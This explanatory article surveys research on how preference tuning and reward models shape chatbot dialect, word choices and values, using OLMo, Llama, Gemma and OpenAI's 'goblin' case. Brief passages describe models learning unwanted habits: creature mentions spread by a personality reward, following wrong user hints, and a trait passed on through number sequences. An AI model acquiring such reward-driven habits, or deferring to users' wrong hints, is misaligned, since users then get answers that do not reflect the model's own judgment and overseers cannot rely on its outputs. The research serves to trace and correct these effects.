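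The models answered every version, and the researchers measured how far the replies moved towards the user's variety:

convergence ratio = (features in replies to the variety − features in replies to the standard twins) / (features in requests in the variety − features in the standard twins)

A ratio of 0 means that the user's variety made no difference to the replies, and 1 means that the replies differed as much as the requests did. If the British requests contain four British spellings per 100 words and their twins contain none, a ratio of 0.171 means that replies to the British requests contain about 0.7 more British spellings per 100 words than replies to the twins. The researchers ignored any run of four words that a reply shared with the request, so repeating the user's phrases didn't count.

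The count covers only part of each dialect. For AAL, it includes "ain't", "y'all" and multiple negation but not verbs without -s, as in "who keep", or omitted forms of "be". The programs that detect those last two features wrongly reported them in more than half of some models' replies to standard requests.

### Where the matching disappears

The table shows the ratios for OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model received each request as part of a transcript between a user and an assistant.

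| User's English | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Informal standard | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| AAL | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Singlish | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

DPO reduced the matching of informal English in all 10 lineages and of British spelling, a high-status system, in nine. Later reinforcement learning on checkable problems changed little. After DPO, OLMo-2-7B still answered formal requests more formally, with a matching ratio of 0.141.

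The base figures depend heavily on how the researchers presented the request. The base model's ratio for informal English was 0.023 when they used a transcript and 0.413 when they used the chat formatting of the later versions. The ratio for British spelling varied less, from 0.136 to 0.174 across three formats. Only three of the six lineages tested in all three formats showed a fall in the spelling ratio from base to SFT in every format. The fall from SFT to DPO is better evidence because the formatting stayed the same.

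AAL matching was low from the start on the constructed requests, at most 0.022 in any format. But on 225 real AAL tweets, base OLMo-2-7B reached 0.150 with the chat formatting, close to its ratio for British spelling. This fell to 0.008 after SFT and was 0.009 after DPO. The model had almost stopped matching real AAL before preference tuning began, which suggests that the drop came from the example answers used in SFT rather than from anyone's choices between answers.

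The tuned models could still write AAL. When instructed to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2-7B used AAL features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default. Anyone who looks only at default replies could wrongly conclude that the model can't write the dialect.

Kou and colleagues also sent 100 of the requests to five commercial chatbots. None had a ratio above 0.009 for AAL, but all five answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin. These replies don't clearly point to Nigerian annotators, since the highest ratios came from two Chinese companies' models, Kimi-K2.5 (0.502) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.385), and the lowest came from GPT-5.3-chat (0.116). Pidgin is also so different from standard English that a chatbot may treat it as a separate language and reply in it, just as it would answer a French question in French.

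### Prestige or spelling

Before running the main experiments, the researchers used studies of people's attitudes to rank the varieties by prestige. British English came first, Australian English second, and the other four tied for last. The convergence ratios of base OLMo-2-7B already followed this order, with a rank correlation of 0.778, which rose to 0.845 after DPO. Tuning lowered the ratios but didn't create the order, much as reward models can inherit values from their base models.

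These correlations show only that the British and Australian ratios were above the other four. With four of the six varieties tied, the highest possible correlation is 0.845, and a correlation of 0.778 results when Australian English ranks first and British English second.

Kou and colleagues also counted different kinds of features for British and Australian English than for the other four varieties. The Australian measure used only spelling and the British one mostly spelling, while the others used grammar, vocabulary and particles such as Singlish "lah". A model can write "colour" for "color" without changing anything else in a sentence, and its training data includes both spellings in millions of edited texts. Kou and colleagues accept that their comparison doesn't separate prestige from type of feature. A fairer test would include the grammar of a prestigious variety and the spellings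 of a stigmatized one.

The gap between prestigious and stigmatized varieties shrank during preference tuning, although the researchers had predicted it would grow most at that stage. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO. These figures also count formal and informal standard English as prestigious. If annotators' snobbery had created the gap, it should have widened when the model was trained on their choices.

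### Reading what an update favours

Two models can both answer everyone in standard English and still differ in how close they are to doing otherwise. To detect this, Kou and colleagues took a standard reply, made a second version of it in the user's variety, and checked how much each training stage changed the probability of both. For each reply they calculated

change = (log probability after the stage − log probability before it) / number of tokens

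The unit is the nat, which is based on the natural logarithm. An increase of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 100-token reply, which makes the whole reply about seven times as probable.

The matching bonus compares these changes after a request in the variety and after its standard twin:

matching bonus = (change for matching reply − change for standard reply, after the variety request) − (the same difference after the standard twin)

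Suppose a user asks how to paint a hall, and the two replies differ only in "colour" and "color". The figures here are invented.

| Request | Change for "colour" reply | Change for "color" reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | +0.030 | +0.010 | +0.020 |
| American | −0.005 | +0.010 | −0.015 |

The bonus is 0.020 − (−0.015) = 0.035. It is positive because the update helped the "colour" reply more when the user had written in British English. The model may still write "color" to both users if the "color" reply was much more probable before the update.

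The second subtraction removes any preference that applies to all users. If an update lowered an AAL reply by 0.040 relative to the standard one after both requests, the bonus would be 0, even though AAL replies had become less likely for everyone. The bonus can't detect a general penalty on AAL like the one reward models gave to machine-translated answers. It measures only whether training made the model more or less responsive to the user's own variety.

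### British spelling against AAL and Singlish

In the DPO stage of OLMo-2-7B, the average bonus was 0.002 for British spelling, 0.001 for Australian spelling, −0.018 for AAL and −0.007 for Singlish. The two spellings average 0.0015 and the two dialects −0.0125, a difference of 0.014. Almost all of this difference comes from the negative figures for AAL and Singlish, since the update barely favored British spelling.

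Some updates raise improbable replies in general, and dialect replies are usually improbable. The researchers therefore fitted a regression to the bonuses:

bonus = constant + b × (spelling or dialect) + c × (log probability of the matching reply before DPO) + d × (its length)

The adjusted contrast, coefficient b, was positive in all 10 lineages, with a pooled value of 0.020 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.027). Without the adjustment, the contrast was positive in nine lineages, with a pooled value of 0.011 and an interval that starts at zero.

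Adjustment reversed the sign of OLMo-2-32B's contrast. DPO increased the model's responsiveness to every variety, most of all to Singlish, so the unadjusted contrast was −0.031. After adjustment it was +0.012. The unadjusted figure describes how training affected the actual replies, while the adjusted one estimates the effect if the spelling and dialect replies had been equally probable beforehand. But dialect replies are improbable largely because they are in dialect. If few Singlish replies were as probable as the British ones, the adjusted figure also depends on the regression's assumption that the relationship is linear.

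The preregistered test gave much weaker support. It estimated a positive effect of prestige in nine lineages, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only two, and the pooled estimate was 0.006, with an interval from −0.030 to 0.041. The researchers added the test behind the 10-out-of-10 result later and fitted it to individual lineages after seeing the data for OLMo-2-32B.

The registered test uses the four varieties as a sample to check whether prestigious varieties in general do better, but four are too few to tell. The later test checks only whether these two spelling systems did better than AAL and Singlish. The evidence for that narrower claim is reasonably good, though the 10 lineages aren't all independent, since nine come from the Allen Institute and share much of their data. The tenth, Zephyr, comes from Hugging Face.

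SFT can produce a similar contrast without preference data. From base to SFT, the unadjusted figure was 0.035 in OLMo-2-1B and 0.032 in OLMo-2-7B, larger in both models than at the DPO stage.

### Almost no dialect to choose between

The models had few chances to learn about dialect directly from the preference data. Kou and colleagues found AAL or Singlish features in 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference dataset (about 3,000 of 366,700) and 0.64% of those in Tülu 3's.

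Even those figures are too high, because the feature detectors make many mistakes on users' text. When a language model checked eight of the flagged prompts, at most two contained real dialect. When a prompt seemed to contain AAL, the chosen and rejected replies used AAL features equally often in 87% of cases, and the average difference was close to zero.

Like the reward models' training data, this data contained too little AAL for a preference for or against it to affect many choices. The models may instead have applied a general preference for edited prose to dialect. That could explain why British spelling, which is used in edited prose, did better. British spelling may also be more common in the data, but the researchers counted only AAL and Singlish.

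### Adding a known preference

The researchers repeated the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B with extra preference pairs to find out how much dialect the data would need. Each pair had a request in AAL or Singlish, a chosen reply in the same variety and a rejected reply in standard English. The researchers tested the model on features that the added pairs didn't contain.

| Added pairs | Share of the data | Convergence ratio above that of the control |
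|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.000 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.043 |

The last figure is the average of four training runs, which ranged from 0.023 to 0.090. Even on the features in the added pairs, the ratio was only 0.015 after 20,000 pairs. So a group of annotators could have favoured dialect consistently in one comparison out of seven and left almost no trace in this model's replies. A lack of dialect in a model's output is therefore very poor evidence that its annotators disliked dialect.

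With the largest dose, the model also began to use dialect with people who had written in standard English, and one run used the trained features at about four times the users' own rate. The researchers then designed pairs that also penalised too much dialect, and any dialect in replies to standard English requests. These pairs raised the ratio by 0.173 without a detectable increase in dialect for users who wrote in standard English, but in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.017.

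One variation complicates the idea that unusual wording comes mainly from example answers. Fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B on the dialect replies, instead of using them as the preferred replies in pairs, left the ratio unchanged. The researchers ran this variation only once and followed it with DPO on standard replies, which may have erased what the model learned. Still, the experiment shows that preference pairs can introduce dialect when someone deliberately writes it into them.

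It is hard to infer a reward from a model's language, even when the reward is known and the inference can be checked. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three families of models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. For two of their three tuning methods, the reward came mostly from a program that detects dialect grammar. The method that optimised this reward most aggressively produced the fewest recognisable dialect markers in all three families. A linguist who examined only the finished models would have misjudged which methods rewarded dialect most strongly.

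### Who chose the preferred answers

The developers' papers show that AI did most of the choosing between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. For 19,890 of the 8B model's 271,409 pairs, GPT-4o instead rewrote the prompt to drop a requirement, and the answer to the altered prompt became the rejected one.

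| Lineages | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|
| Zephyr | GPT-4's scores |
| Tülu 3 and four sizes of OLMo 2 | GPT-4o's ratings, plus some pairs made by altering the prompt |
| Two OLMo 3 models | The size of the model that wrote the answer, plus some choices by a GPT model |
| Two Tülu 2 models | Probably GPT-4's scores |

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same rating method as Tülu 3's, with answers from about 20 models. *Zephyr* (2023) used the UltraFeedback dataset, and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that models trained on this dataset learn from more capable models rather than directly from human feedback. Tülu 2's developers found that UltraFeedback generally did better than other open preference datasets, so they probably trained their models on it too.

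OLMo 3's data are the furthest from human judgment. Its developers used a method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that treats a larger model's answer as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected, without asking anyone to compare them. For the reasoning version described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the larger model was Qwen3 32B and the smaller was Qwen3 0.6B. If the large Qwen model matches British spelling more often than the small one, DPO will teach OLMo to do the same, even though no one expressed a preference for it.

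The contrast between spelling and dialect appeared with GPT-4's scores, GPT-4o's ratings and pairs based largely on model size. The largest adjusted contrast, 0.047, came from OLMo-3.1-32B. Annotators didn't label these data, so no annotator population can be the direct source of the preference. People could still have influenced it indirectly, through the training of GPT-4 and GPT-4o or the example answers used in SFT, but the contrast can't show who they were.

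The same contrast appears in models from companies that may have used more human feedback. Kou and colleagues examined 14 further updates in models such as Mistral, Qwen, Falcon and Granite. Most of these updates covered all of post-training at once. The adjusted contrast was clearly positive in 12 and inconclusive in two. Because the companies are based in France, China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, a pattern common to nearly all of them does little to distinguish one annotator pool from another.

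A direct test would keep the answers fixed and change only who judges them. The Tülu 3 team came close by taking prompts from datasets with human labels, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and using its own method to produce new answers and AI labels. The resulting models performed better than those trained on the original data, but because both the answers and the labels changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human judgments. Researchers could have GPT-4o judge the original answers, tune one copy of a model on its choices and another on the annotators', and compare the matching bonuses. They would first need to add replies in several dialects, because otherwise the human and AI judges would again have almost no dialect differences to disagree about.

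## Two traits traced to sources other than annotators

Researchers have traced two traits of AI models to sources other than annotators. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tend to give higher scores to words like "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma tend to give higher scores to words like "love", and the underlying language models already differed in the same way. OpenAI's chatbots developed a habit of mentioning goblins after the company rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. Someone who had only the models' text could have attributed both traits to annotators.

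### Scoring every one-word answer

Most tests of a reward model depend on which texts the researcher decides to score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided that choice by having ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including word fragments, bits of code and emoji. A small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love". A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "freedom" highest.

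Comparing the ten models couldn't establish that the starting model caused this. The choice of Llama or Gemma by itself accounted for about 27% of the variation in how far the models' rankings differed, but almost all of that disappeared once the researchers controlled for each model's rank on the RewardBench leaderboard. However, three of the four Gemma-based models ranked in the top five, and all six Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th, so the two explanations are hard to separate without training new models.

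### Agency and communion

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues measured the contrast between "freedom" and "love" using two concepts from psychology, "agency" (concern with one's own goals) and "communion" (concern with relationships). A validated dictionary lists words for each, such as "success" and "skills" for agency and "friends" and "relationships" for communion. The researchers put 54 versions of the question to the ten models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the ranks of the listed words.

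When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that scored certain words highly whatever the question would have ranked them high both times. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Words for authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between Llama and Gemma for both questions, so those differences may have little to do with values.

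The effect size for agency and communion was 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the ranks follow bell curves, a rank drawn at random from the favouring group would be better than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The difference is plainer in the top ten answers, where Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words there, but the averages were closer, at 3.7 and 2.3.

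### The same difference before tuning

To find the source, the researchers ranked 82 nouns from the dictionary by the probability that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as an answer. Both the tuned and base versions showed the same split between agency and communion, with the same reversal for the worst thing. The split was somewhat weaker in the base models (F = 43.2, compared with 58.3 in the tuned versions), so Google's and Meta's own post-training may have added to it. These figures treat each wording of the question as a separate observation, so they show that the result is stable across wordings, but not that it would hold for a different list of nouns.

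For all the tokens the two models share, the researchers also calculated the implicit reward that would turn one model into the other. They weighted it so that junk tokens neither model would ever produce don't dominate:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the first model's probability for a token and q is the second's. If a word rises from 2% in the first model to 30% in the second, its score is 0.16 × 2.71, or 0.43. A code fragment that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger logarithm, 6.9, but its score is practically zero.

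To test the formula, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten chosen words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original model. Those ten words ranked in the top ten. A researcher could check Chooi's word-pair distances in the same way, by tuning a model on Nigerian writing and seeing whether it moved towards the Nigerian corpus.

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. No one yet knows what in Google's or Meta's pretraining produced the difference.

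Inheritance of this kind could also affect dialect. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores to words that are more common in English. They suspect this comes from pretraining, but the evidence for the tendency is mixed. After they controlled for how positive or negative each word was, it was significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", eight for "worst" and two for "best". If the tendency is real, a dialect word could score badly because it is rare, even if the annotators liked it.

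### How much preference data it took to shrink the gap

The researchers then trained their own reward models from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical preference data and identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from a collection called Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Varying the amount of data gave these results:

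| Starting models | Comparisons | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly overcome |
| Qwen against either of the others | 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Still large |

It therefore took roughly 100,000 comparisons to deal with one difference in values between two small models. The figure doesn't apply to other cases. Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and its distance from the others seemed, if anything, to widen during training on the Skywork data. The other team's reward models were trained with an extra term to preserve the language model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings.

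Meta gathered 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, so the annotators' choices may have outweighed whatever its reward models inherited. But Meta's models were much larger than the ones in this experiment, and larger models differed more to begin with. Inherited traits are a greater concern for academic groups that train on a public dataset of 50,000 or 80,000 comparisons.

### A reward for a Nerdy personality

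In April 2026, the public learned of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people found a system prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, with instructions for the new GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless clearly relevant. OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026) within days.

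The company had seen the first signs after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming. With GPT-5.4 the words became more common again. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of those responses' mentions of goblins:

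rate in Nerdy responses / rate in all others = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The Nerdy system prompt alone could have produced a rate 78 times as high, since it asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. So OpenAI checked the training by comparing the rewards for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That percentage doesn't measure how large the advantage was, though even a small one can be enough to reinforce the habit.

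OpenAI doesn't explain how it built this reward or why it favoured mentions of creatures. If the reward was based on people's choices, those people would have been judging how well an answer fitted the company's idea of a nerdy mentor, not choosing the words they use at home. The investigation is strong evidence about which reward was responsible, but much weaker evidence about why that reward favoured mentions of goblins.

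### How a word rises without anyone wanting it

A reward for playfulness can make a particular word more common if the word tends to appear in playful answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can recognise in the output:

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and s

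Here ω is the factor by which a training step multiplied an output's probability, and s is 1 if the output has the trait and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of outputs mention a creature and training makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is 0.10 × 1.5 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.05, and the frequency rises from 10% to 15%. Both numbers are the same whether the reward favoured creatures, favoured jokes that happened to contain them, or came from annotators who grew up reading fairy tales.

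Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Some of the models learned to follow the hints almost always, even when the hints were wrong. This happened in one of three runs when the hints were right 50% of the time, and in two of three when they were right 75% or 90% of the time. Runs with equally reliable hints had the same reward and differed only in random choices, such as which problems came up. Two models can therefore end up with opposite habits by chance, so a difference between two companies' chatbots isn't enough to show that their annotators differed.

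### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The absolute increases could still have been very different. For example, if mentions tripled in both conditions, they might have risen from 3% to 9% of outputs with the prompt and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it.

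An experiment on smaller models suggests that such a habit spreads more widely to other prompts when the training prompt puts the model in a state similar to its default one. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that mentioned goblins, each time under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested them under all 15. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the rest, a difference of 16.6 percentage points. When the prompt described a playful mentor, the difference was 61.9 points, so the habit spread much less. Across four habits, the correlation between similarity to the default state and spread was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

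These results make it less likely that mentions of goblins would have spread far from the Nerdy prompt alone. But Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on goblin answers with no special prompt before training it on them again under a particular one. The extra round reduced the average difference across three prompts from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of that drop is automatic, because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. Still, it shows that the personality prompt matters little once the word is part of ordinary answers.

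Mentioning goblins could have become part of ordinary answers because OpenAI reuses its models' outputs in training. The company describes a loop in which playful answers are rewarded, some of them mention goblins, the model produces more like them, and those outputs are then used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When staff searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never had it, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

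The evidence for this second route is less direct than the evidence about the reward. The words were in the data, but OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without those examples. It later removed the reward and filtered the data, so the behaviour of later models can't show how much each contributed.

Filtering out particular words may also miss a trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes earlier work by Cloud and colleagues, who prompted one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. As the newer paper's title suggests, the effect may depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added parameters. If so, it may not occur when a company trains a whole model.

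### What the text alone would have suggested

A linguist who has only the answers of two chatbots could mistake a trait of the base models for a preference of the annotators. If a chatbot tuned with a Llama-based reward model talks more about freedom, and one tuned with a Gemma-based reward model talks more about love, the linguist could reasonably guess that the first company's annotators came from more individualistic societies. Collecting more answers would make the difference more certain without correcting the explanation, and moving to larger models might make the guess look even better. The best evidence against it would come from the base models.

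Outsiders could at least see the goblin trend. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, as finding in its own traffic that GPT models had used such words more over time. One commenter guessed that models trying to write well overuse one or two tricks. That is fairly close to OpenAI's explanation, but it doesn't identify a personality setting as the source.

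A linguist who followed the approach people took with "delve" would have looked up "goblin" in national corpora. Some country always comes first in such a count, so it would have been easy to write a theory about annotators there. Before March 2026, a user who tried each personality could have discovered that Nerdy mentioned goblins often, and the obvious conclusion would have been that its playful prompt was the cause. Users of GPT-5.5 didn't have even that clue, because the personality was gone by then.

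### The access that made the tracing possible

| Evidence | Llama and Gemma | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores | Ten public reward models | Internal rewards for outputs with and without the words |
| Earlier stages | Published base and tuned models | Mention rates during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Training data | Two public preference datasets | GPT-5.5's SFT data |
| New training | Matched reward models built for the study | None reported |
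| Users' conversations | Not needed | ChatGPT responses sorted by personality |

University researchers could do everything in the middle column because Meta and Google had published the models. Christian and colleagues have also released their code and the intermediate versions of their reward models. Only OpenAI could have assembled the evidence in the last column. Applying Soubki and colleagues' method to a commercial model also requires internal access, because the method compares the probability of the same output before and after each training step. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a similar framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such tools could help companies trace traits much earlier, but outsiders will benefit only if the companies share their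 findings.

### Room for an annotator effect

Both cases are consistent with annotators leaving some trace. In the reward-model experiments, the preference data changed the scores. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. The most likely source of these shifts is whoever or whatever made the choices in that data. Christian and colleagues also think preference tuning works well on style and tone. If they are right, annotators may influence a model's dialect more than its ranking of freedom and love.

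The goblin case even supports part of Hern's theory about "delve", because it shows that a reward for a certain kind of prose can spread an odd word through a commercial chatbot, as Hern supposed Nigerian annotators' votes had done. For the goblins, OpenAI compared the rewards of outputs with and without the word, but nobody has published that comparison for "delve". OpenAI could take the preference data behind the early versions of ChatGPT, find the pairs in which only one answer contained "delve", and count how often that answer won. If it also recorded where its annotators lived, it could count separately for each country. A preference among Nigerian annotators that the others didn't share would be the first direct evidence for the theory, while an equal preference everywhere would count heavily against it.

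## Whether the mix of annotators can be recovered from a pooled reward model

A few public datasets record who made each choice, so researchers can pool choices from people whose backgrounds they know and see how much of the difference between groups remains. So far, they have found that little does. A researcher who had measured each group's preferences could in principle still estimate the groups' shares of the pool, but the measured differences are mostly small, and many recorded choices are unstable. Dialect corpora are a poor substitute for measured preferences, because people may not want an assistant to write as they do.

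### What pooling throws away

Suppose half of an annotator pool chooses the more formal of two answers 80% of the time, and the other half chooses it 40% of the time. The pooled rate is 60%, so the reward model learns the same score gap as it would from a pool in which everyone chose the formal answer 60% of the time. Even with more comparisons of the same two answers, the scores wouldn't show which pool the model learned from.

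The original records can help distinguish the mixed pool from the uniform one. If every annotator makes two such comparisons, 40% of the mixed pool will pick the formal answer both times, compared with 36% of the uniform pool. In the mixed pool, someone who picked it both times has an 80% chance of belonging to the half that prefers it. But standard training doesn't link choices made by the same person, so the reward model can't use this information.

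Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what the reward model does keep. With unlimited data on every pair of answers, it ranks the answers by their Borda count, which is also a voting rule:

Borda count of A = average, over all the answers, of the chance that an annotator prefers A to that answer

Suppose annotators compare a formal letter, a plain one and a chatty one. If half of them rank the letters in that order and half in the reverse order, every letter beats every other letter half the time, and all three get the same score. Annotators who clicked at random would produce the same scores. A reward model that scores formal and chatty writing equally may therefore have learned from two groups with opposite preferences or from people with no preference.

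Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot for college applicants learns from its users whether to mention Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer other content. Poorer users need the information badly, but their choices count no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons don't reveal which answer has the highest average value to the people choosing.

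They also propose a partial remedy, a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. Its r² measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers rather than from something the model can't see. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, which annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture.

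An outsider would find it hard to use r² to detect a mixture of nationalities. A second version of the method gave an r² of 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, so a low value is weak evidence of a mixture without separate datasets to compare it with. Careless choices by annotators would also lower r². Even a clear result would show only that the data were mixed, not which groups were in the mixture.

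### How much a person's background explains

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Some regional differences look large. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. But the rankings varied considerably between random samples of 100 participants, so chance may explain part of these differences.

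*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a much larger study, found that preferences differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. Its 23,404 participants, in the United States and Britain, compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second and tenth. If a company's annotators in one country are mostly young, a researcher could therefore mistake young people's preferences for national ones.

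These rankings show that groups differ on average, but not how well a person's background predicts their individual judgments. Some evidence comes from *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024), which predicted individual annotators' toxicity ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The best system had an average error of 0.75 using only the text, 0.71 with the annotator's demographics added, and 0.66 with the annotator's past ratings added instead. Demographics reduced the error by about 5%, and past ratings by 12%.

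A small average effect can hide a large difference in one group. According to *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), annotators' demographics and unexplained error together accounted for 8% of the variation in sexism labels, and differences between tweets accounted for most of the rest. Yet the odds that an annotator from Africa would label a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If the comparison group labelled a tweet sexist half the time, annotators from Africa would do so about 6% of the time. A gap that wide in preference data would be very useful for estimating a pool's make-up, but this one is in sexism labels, and the same people might differ much less when choosing between two polite answers.

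The best evidence on choices between answers comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM that brought back 530 of the original participants about two years later. Each compared four models without knowing which was which.

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Tuned on PRISM, with a learned profile of each participant | 31.8% |
| Tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences | 28.5% |
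| Generic Llama | 22.0% |
| Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from pooled preferences, and knowing the individual added little. Either these people mostly wanted the same things, or about 45 ratings per person were too few to learn how they differed. The model with a description in its prompt did poorly, but this is weaker evidence about demographics because its answers were shorter and participants tended to prefer longer ones.

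### A group that reward models did notice

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for traces of annotators' backgrounds in reward models themselves. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced to help models learn more varied preferences. For each dataset they trained 25 small reward models on different random parts of the data. They then calculated, for every comparison,

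memorisation = chance of predicting the choice after training on it − chance of predicting it without training on it

A second model estimated how much each feature of the answers and the annotators contributed to this difference. In PRISM, the annotator's background contributed modestly, and the most important feature was which language model had written the answers. In Community Alignment, background was the second most important group of features, mainly because reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of unseen annotators with no more than a secondary education.

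Almost all of these annotators joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators organised to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these annotators' English proficiency or the topics they discussed. They conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the annotators' prompts and preferences.

The poor predictions for less educated annotators are weak evidence that the group shared a distinctive taste. The researchers held out annotators at random, so most of the group were probably still in the training data. If the group had shared a taste, the reward models should have learned it and predicted the held-out members' choices fairly well. Erratic choices or individual quirks would explain the poor predictions at least as well as a shared taste would. The researchers could connect the errors to this group only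 because they had the annotators' records.

### Solving for the shares

A researcher could work backwards from a reward model after measuring each group's preferences separately. This would require recruiting people from every group and having them choose between pairs of answers that differ in one feature. The researcher would then score the same pairs with the reward model and convert the gaps into choice rates with the Bradley-Terry formula. Here is an invented example with three groups:

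| Choice | Group A | Group B | Group C | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal letter over casual letter | 80% | 40% | 60% | 66% |
| British spelling over American | 70% | 50% | 30% | 54% |

If a, b and c are the groups' shares of the training choices, then

0.8a + 0.4b + 0.6c = 0.66

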